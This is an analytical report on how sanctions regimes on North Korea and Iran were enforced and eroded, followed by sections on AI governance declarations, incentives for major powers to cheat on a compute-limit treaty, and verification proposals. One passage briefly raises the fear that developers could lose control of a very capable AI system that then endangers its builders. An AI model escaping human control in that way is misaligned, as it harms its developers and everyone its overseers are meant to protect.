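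The UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea never prevented large violations. It reported that North Korea had exceeded the oil cap every year from 2018, and nothing happened to the suppliers. The panel's closure probably made less difference to North Korea's trade than Russia's need for ammunition did.

The rest of the sanctions system still works to some extent. On 13 November 2026 the sanctions committee, which includes China and Russia, amended an entry on its North Korea list, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The monitoring team's reports also lead to action outside the UN. In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and its workers abroad. North Korea replied that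 pressure would not affect its status as a nuclear power, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Iran and the deal of 2015

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after finding that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years. The Council adopted six resolutions between July 2006 and June 2010. It first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for a bomb. It later restricted nuclear and missile trade, froze assets and banned Iran's arms exports. The last resolution, 1929, also banned the sale of heavy weapons to Iran and set up a panel of experts.

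China and Russia voted for all six resolutions on Iran. In 2010 Russia also cancelled a sale of S-300 air defence missiles to Iran, although resolution 1929 did not clearly cover them. It reversed that decision in 2015 and delivered the missiles in 2016.

The UN never banned Iran's oil exports. They roughly halved in 2012, after the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to punish foreign banks and companies that helped pay for it. The UN resolutions made such measures easier to justify, but most of the economic harm came from governments acting on their own.

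In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection. In return, the others would lift most of their nuclear sanctions. The Council endorsed this deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in resolution 2231 and ended its own sanctions in January 2016.

### How snapback reversed the veto

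The Western governments were willing to lift the UN sanctions only if they could bring them back. Under the usual rules, Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do that. The negotiators solved this with a procedure in resolution 2231 that diplomats called snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. No court or committee has to confirm the accusation.
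2. A period of 30 days begins.
3. A Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. Unless the Council adopts that resolution before the 30 days are over, the old sanctions apply again.

One permanent member can normally protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, however, the old sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted. That resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. In effect, China and Russia gave up in advance their power to protect Iran from the old sanctions, but only for ten years, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

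### The American exit and the failed snapback of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the deal's limits. Leaving did not breach a treaty, because the deal was a political agreement. Whether the United States violated resolution 2231 is less clear, because in that resolution the Council only "calls upon" states to support the deal.

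The United States then restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand by 2020, although no UN sanctions on its economy were in force and the European governments opposed the American policy. From 2019, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits.

In August 2020 the United States tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. China and Russia voted against the draft, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later the United States announced that it was triggering snapback. It argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that nothing in the text removed it.

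Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal because it had left. They had good evidence, since the White House had titled its 2018 order "Ceasing U.S. Participation". The Council's president took no action on the American notification. In September 2020 the United States declared that all UN sanctions were back, but neither the UN nor other major governments acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

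### The European snapback of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Hundreds of kilograms of it were enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. Inspectors had lost track of that material after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

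The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume cooperation, but it set no deadlines, and nobody could check before the 30 days ran out whether Iran was carrying it out.

South Korea, then president of the Council, proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the nuclear deal for six months, and the vote was the same. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so the Europeans did not need a veto to block them. The old sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September (8 p.m. on the 27th in New York).

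The UN sanctions on Iran included a freeze on some assets, an arms embargo, and bans on enriching uranium and testing ballistic missiles, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

Russia's deputy ambassador denied that snapback had happened or ever would (RFE/RL, 2025). China and Russia argue that the Europeans lost the right to use snapback because they kept some of their own sanctions, sided with the United States after it left the deal, and did not first exhaust the deal's dispute procedure. Russia used similar reasoning against the United States in 2020, when its foreign minister cited the ICJ's Namibia opinion, which held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

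The argument was strong in 2020, when the United States had left the deal, but it is weaker against the Europeans, who never left. By the time they refused to lift some sanctions in 2023, Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for four years. Resolution 2231 also does not require a state to have kept its own commitments before it can notify the Council. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored and has put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

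### A committee that cannot meet

Snapback formally restored the sanctions committee and the panel of experts, but both needed the cooperation of China and Russia. The committee held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). China and Russia apparently blocked both an American proposal to update the sanctions list and the eight experts whom the UN proposed for the panel. The Council must appoint such experts by consensus, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026), so the panel never had any members.

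The Western powers could at least keep the subject on the agenda. In March 2026 Russia objected to a meeting on the committee's work, but the Council held it after a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Eleven members voted for the meeting, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Security Council Report. But there was no report to discuss, because China and Russia had blocked that too. The same thing happened in June. Liberia suggested that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being.

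Because China and Russia refused to recognise the Iran committee, members also could not agree on who would lead any of the Council's committees in 2026. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Two of the Council's permanent members considered its work on Iran's nuclear programme finished.

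A week later, on 17 September, the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American deputy ambassador accused China and Russia of stifling reports that would implicate them, according to the Associated Press, and complained that governments had also delayed or refused the appointment of experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic. China blamed the impasse on the American exit from the deal, Global Issues reported. The panel had never begun work, so the veto had more legal than practical effect.

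The committee's mandate, unlike the panel's, has no end date (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). The United States said it would concentrate on appointing a chair for the committee and updating its list (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Either step would need Chinese and Russian consent. By 1 October, the United States was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The eleven-state team that monitors sanctions on North Korea is the obvious model.

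### Do the restored sanctions on Iran bite?

Oil shipments are a poor test of the UN sanctions because the restored resolutions do not ban them. Ship-tracking companies estimated that Iran exported roughly 1.5 to 2 million barrels a day in late 2025, mostly to China. After the war began in February 2026, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Nobody can now separate the effect of the UN sanctions on Iran's trade from the effects of the war and American sanctions.

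Other governments' behaviour is more informative. The European Union brought back its own oil and banking restrictions the day after snapback, but it already traded little with Iran. Turkey, a neighbour that buys Iranian gas, froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list. By June 2026 the sanctions committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, which shows that some governments took the freeze seriously enough to ask before releasing money. China and Russia answered each request by saying that they did not consider themselves bound, but no member objected, so the requests went through.

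The arms embargo depends much more on the two powers that reject it. An American ambassador has accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The helicopters would be the clearer violation, because the ban on Iranian arms exports that the ambassador cited was not in force between January 2016 and September 2025 and so could not cover missiles that Russia received in those years. No UN panel exists to check either claim.

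### Law without monitors

A binding resolution remains useful to governments that want to apply it. They can freeze assets or refuse a cargo without justifying a policy of their own, and some have domestic laws that put UN lists into effect automatically. The resolutions on North Korea also leave China and Russia without a legal excuse for not enforcing them, since neither denies that those sanctions are in force. On Iran, both have gone further and deny that the sanctions are in force, so other governments that would rather trade with Iran can now cite the legal opinion of two permanent members.

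When monitoring ends, the Council loses evidence gathered by more than one side. UN panels normally included experts from all five permanent members, which made their findings harder to dismiss but also gave Chinese and Russian experts a chance to soften them. The eleven-state team can publish whatever its members agree on, but it relies heavily on those members' intelligence, and a government in Africa or Asia may see the team's reports as Western accusations.

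Enforcement depends more on the states that trade with the target than on monitors. The sanctions on North Korea reduced its recorded exports most in 2018, when China applied them. The UN panel monitoring the sanctions documented violations for six more years without a similar effect. Since the panel ended, satellites, ship tracking and missile debris have supplied much of the same information, but Russia has kept buying from North Korea.

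The Iranian case also shows a gap in snapback. Its designers protected the return of sanctions from a veto but left the appointment of experts to consensus and the renewal of their mandate to an ordinary vote. They could have made both automatic for as long as the sanctions lasted. That would have given the Council a working panel, though China and Russia could still have refused to admit it or to act on its findings.

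## What have the major powers promised on AI, and what would tempt them to break a stricter agreement?

No treaty sets out what governments must do about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), as the Security Council resolutions did for North Korea and Iran. By the end of 2026 the major powers had signed several declarations about AI and agreed to keep talking, but had accepted no legal limit on how powerful a system they or their companies may build.

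### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. China and the United States signed, but Russia did not. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate on studying the risks. Like the Helsinki Final Act, the declaration is only politically binding, but it is much vaguer because it does not commit its signatories to stop any activity.

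Support for later declarations has shifted from one summit to the next. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States joined a ministerial statement on identifying severe risks, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other governments endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In New Delhi in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration on voluntary cooperation, although the head of the American delegation said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. At a conference in Spain the same month, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a declaration on military AI, but China and the United States declined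 to sign it.

Only nine months separated the Seoul and Paris summits, and the main thing that changed in Washington in that time was the president.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI systems are used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China and Russia have not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

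Even if every country ratified the treaty, it would do little to limit frontier AI. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The treaty entirely excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore train an extremely powerful model for its intelligence agencies without breaching the treaty. These exemptions made it easier for governments to sign, as they do in many shallow treaties.

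### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China had not publicly taken this position before, but the statement gave neither country a way to check what the other's command systems do.

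President Trump and Xi went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far beyond human abilities. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's text uses "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue but would matter a great deal in a treaty banning superintelligence.

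The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

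Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he described the agreement in different ways (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

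Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi told him that their countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China may be sincere, but a country that is behind in AI also has a selfish reason to recommend restraint.

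### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

When governments met in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that most governments at the meeting backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow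 to agree to negotiations of any kind. On the last night, the plan's supporters replaced "protocol" with "instrument", dropped the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and finally changed "negotiate" to "elaborate". The parties will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be binding.

Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia, and so does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold says that the Americans helped weaken the text earlier in the week but that the final objections came from Russia. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but the three strongest military powers all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

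The UN General Assembly has also created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but both deal only with non-military uses. The panel summarises research and cannot tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing its members, and only Paraguay voted the same way.

### Is there a compliance record yet?

| Commitment | United States | China | Legal force |
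|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Joined | Did not join | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not signed | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
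| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Apparently none |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent | Apparently none |

These commitments have produced almost no record of compliance, so they offer little basis for predicting how either power would treat a real limit. Most are too vague to break. The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions are more definite, but outsiders cannot inspect command systems to verify them, and both governments may have intended to keep humans in charge anyway. The first clear test may be whether each government uses the incident channel when an incident embarrasses its own companies.

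### Why AI differs from nuclear weapons

A much stricter agreement between China and the United States might cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. The usual precedent is nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw on it. Several of the differences these works identify between AI and nuclear weapons would make an AI treaty more tempting to break.

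The first is AI's civilian value. A state that scraps a thousand warheads loses no economic growth, and may save money. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a state that holds back its best models may also give up new medicines, cheaper software and higher productivity. Those losses would recur every year, even if the other side complied perfectly. Xi told the Shenzhen summit that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS.

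Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. A company could exceed the cap for profit and put its country in breach, as Chinese foam makers did with CFC-11. But a Chinese or American government that wanted the forbidden model would have much more reason to ignore the violation than China had when the product was cheap foam. Companies can also lobby against the limit and help design ways around it that look legal.

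AI also changes much faster than missiles. A limit of 1,550 warheads means roughly the same thing after ten years, but a limit on computing power does not, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of chips. The parties would have to revise the limit often, and each revision would let an unhappy government reopen the whole bargain. Without revisions, they could obey the limit and still build the systems they had meant to prevent.

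A violation might also be impossible to reverse. Soviet workers could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has them can copy. Hatz notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A government caught with an illegal model could delete it in front of inspectors but keep another copy, or keep the discoveries it had already made with the model.

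### Unequal computing power

The two countries would start from unequal positions. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced AI chip that American export controls allow China to buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model that still requires a licence. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. He thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in showing that the controls work. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

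The gap gives each side a different reason to defect. The United States would give up more by accepting a cap, but it might not need to cheat, because it could leave the treaty and use its existing data centres at once. A notice period would therefore protect China very little. China has more to gain from a treaty that holds the Americans back, but it could also use the pause to catch up in secret.

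China might never sign a cap on AI that kept it behind the United States. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals are likely to distrust any AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

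### The repeated game with a larger prize

In the repeated game described earlier, a state receives 3 per period while both comply, 5 if it cheats on a rival that complies, and 1 after cooperation breaks down. Now suppose that an illegal AI project is worth 50 instead of 5. If the rival notices after one period, the condition for complying becomes

d ≥ (50 − 3) / (50 − 1) = 47 / 49 ≈ 0.96.

| Periods before the rival notices | Required discount factor, cheating payoff of 5 | Required discount factor, cheating payoff of 50 |
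|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.996 |

Downs and colleagues assumed a discount factor of 0.95 in their model of tariffs. A state that patient would earn 60 by complying forever. Cheating for one period would earn it only 24 with the old payoff but 69 with the new one, so with the new payoff it would cheat even though its rival noticed quickly.

Rapid technological change makes it even harder for a state to be patient. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that new technology makes the treaty irrelevant, the state has less future cooperation to lose, and its discount factor effectively falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9). That would still be high enough to sustain an ordinary treaty, but far too low to sustain this one.

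The number 50 is invented, and nobody knows what an illegal lead in AI would be worth. Still, the calculation shows that a government can rationally keep ordinary treaties and break a stricter one on AI without becoming any less patient. A good record on ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that the government would keep the AI agreement.

### When punishment comes too late

The model works for a large prize but not a decisive one, because every version of the calculation assumes that the victim can later punish the cheat by withdrawing its own cooperation, which lowers the cheat's payoff to 1. If the illegal project gives a state such a lead that its rival can no longer catch up or retaliate, the cheat may continue to receive 10 or 20 in every later period.

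If cheating brings a lasting payoff above the 3 a state would get by complying, no discount factor is high enough to make compliance worthwhile. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state cares more about a lasting advantage. Even an uncertain advantage can be enough. Suppose that cheating brings 5 at first, and then either 20 or 1 in every later period. For a state with a discount factor of 0.95, a chance of about 10 per cent of getting the 20 is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A leader who doubts that AI could ever be decisive might still be unwilling to act on that doubt, or to trust that the rival would.

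One state may not be able to get so far ahead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Soviet spies had got deep inside the American programme. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak in the same way, even under wartime secrecy, and that rivals would stay close behind. But a rival that had the ideas might still fall behind if it had only a small fraction of the chips.

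Punishment could also come earlier. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI facilities, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". This would restore the missing penalty only if states discovered the rival's project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that the treaty was meant to make less likely.

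### If uncontrolled AI endangers the cheat too

All these figures are based on the assumption that a state would benefit from building the forbidden system. But many researchers fear that developers could lose control of a very capable system, which would then endanger the country that built it as much as its rivals. A leader who shares this fear would expect to gain much less from breaking the agreement.

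The patient state would earn 69 by cheating and 60 by complying. If it thought the project had a 13 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that left it with nothing, the expected value of cheating would fall to 60, the same as for complying. If the disaster instead left it with a loss of 200, a chance of a little over 3 per cent would have the same effect.

A shared danger also makes the treaty's collapse more frightening. If both states expect an unrestrained race to be worth −50 per period instead of 1, the required discount factor falls from 0.96 to 0.47, slightly lower than in the original game, even with the prize of 50. But this fear deters cheating only if the threat to resume the race is believable, and a government that considers the race suicidal may hesitate to carry it out.

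In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Governments do not agree about AI in the way that everyone agreed, after Hiroshima, that the bomb worked.

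Leaders' beliefs about AI's dangers are therefore critical, and the public evidence about Trump and Xi is mixed. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more cautious. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted it had some bad elements. Someone who holds that view would not expect an American AI project to destroy America, so would not discount the project's value much.

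Fear can also make a race worse if each government mainly fears the other's systems. Bessent argued in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. A government that trusts its own engineers but not its rival's may conclude that it is safest to break the treaty first.

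## How do proposed AI agreements plan to hold a major power to its word?

A government tempted to cheat on an AI agreement must weigh what it would gain against the chance that others will notice in time and respond. Researchers have drafted several agreements meant to make cheating less attractive, though no government has adopted one. The drafts set similar limits on AI but rely on very different pressures to make a major power comply, from concern for its reputation to the threat of a military strike.

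### What the agreements would limit

The proposals mainly limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than data or algorithms.

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction if built soon. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

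Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone with less computing power would find it hard to break the ban.

A limit on compute alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Their proposed agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and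 place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach unnoticed.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling, which experts would revise as algorithms improved. They compare their approach to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers are paid. Chips built to stop at the ceiling, and sellers required to check their customers, would similarly prevent most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest, as tax auditors do.

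Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder treaty in 2025. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. This would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than a flat ban. But rivals can agree more easily on how much compute was used than on whether a risk is acceptable, so a government could more easily dispute an order to pause.

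Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a compute limit like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, and focuses on how the limit should end.

| Proposal | Limit | Who checks or decides | Main restraint on a major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | US and Chinese inspectors, under a US-Chinese council | Inspection, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
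| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a ceiling such as 10²⁵ operations | Auditors, with registers of chips and buyers | Chips that block forbidden training, and control of the chip supply |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Training above a threshold without passing audits | A network of AI safety institutes | Orders to pause |
| Finke | Training above a ceiling that the parties later raise | A new organisation proposes when to raise it, and the parties decide | Reputation |

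### Six layers of verification

The fullest account of how to check such limits is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. An inspecting state would have to establish four things about the other side:

- It reports its AI work accurately.
- The work it reports follows the rules.
- Its known data centres do no large-scale work that it has not reported.
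- It has no secret data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check, so perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if the state could easily build a hidden one.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check all four, which they call layers. Three depend on technology and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
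|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the programs and data they run | False reports and unreported work | Hackers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Traffic that does not match the reported work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the reports | Large amounts of unreported work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
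| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Any violation that staff know about | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Any violation, including secret data centres | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

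If a company reports a training run that should keep its chips busy for 60 days, but the power meters indicate 90 days of work, a third of the work is unexplained. The company could try to hide this by inventing a second, harmless run. Inspectors would therefore repeat random pieces of each reported run on their own computers to see whether they got roughly the same results.

Meters and taps can't find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To cover such sites, the technical layers depend on tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or on building chips and servers that block forbidden work wherever they are.

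Companies and governments would also fear that inspectors might steal their models. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the inspectors' computers inside a site that the inspected state guards. The inspectors would control the computers, and the state would control what information left the site, which could be as little as a yes or a no. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

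The three layers that depend on people assume that a large group cannot keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. But no senior insider exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme for 14 years. A government could also vet and watch a small team, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know.

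### What nobody has built yet

Governments could start interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work with little preparation. The technical layers need years of research and manufacturing, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade them until that work is done.

Security features inside chips need the most development. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high level of official certification. The inspecting state may also distrust the company that designed or made the chips. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

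Separate devices avoid some of these problems, but inspectors might need one for every chip. Engineers still have to design the taps and sensors, protect them from tampering, and write software that can recognise faked training runs. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for research on one leading design, which is very little for a system meant to withstand Chinese or American intelligence agencies.

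Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that chip features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. They know of no significant progress since then. Fitting the features to existing chips could take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven. The institutions may take even longer. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a warning that institutions could need "years or decades", as the nuclear inspection system did.

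Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and would need to know where the data centres were. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. Running at half its top speed, a data centre of that size could do 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. One with 1,000 H100s, which foreign agencies might miss, would take about three weeks.

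Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch large violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit set by Scher and colleagues. A state could therefore break the strictest proposal with a run too small for some of the checks to catch. A higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models.

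Cheating would also become easier during the agreement if countries kept adding chips for permitted uses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier where the leader stopped, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is shorter than even the most optimistic estimate of how long it would take to fit existing chips with secure features. Governments could slow this process by limiting chip production, at a high economic cost. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely, and would use the time it provides to prepare defences against more capable AI.

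A method that works technically may still be unacceptable to governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also does not settle whether someone could violate an agreement with consumer graphics cards, which are too common for inspectors to track.

### Who would judge a breach?

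Scher and colleagues would give this power to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A state with a complaint would first raise it with the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that didn't resolve the complaint, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. It could also order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

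But the Council would decide by consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, which would give them the same protection they have on the Security Council.

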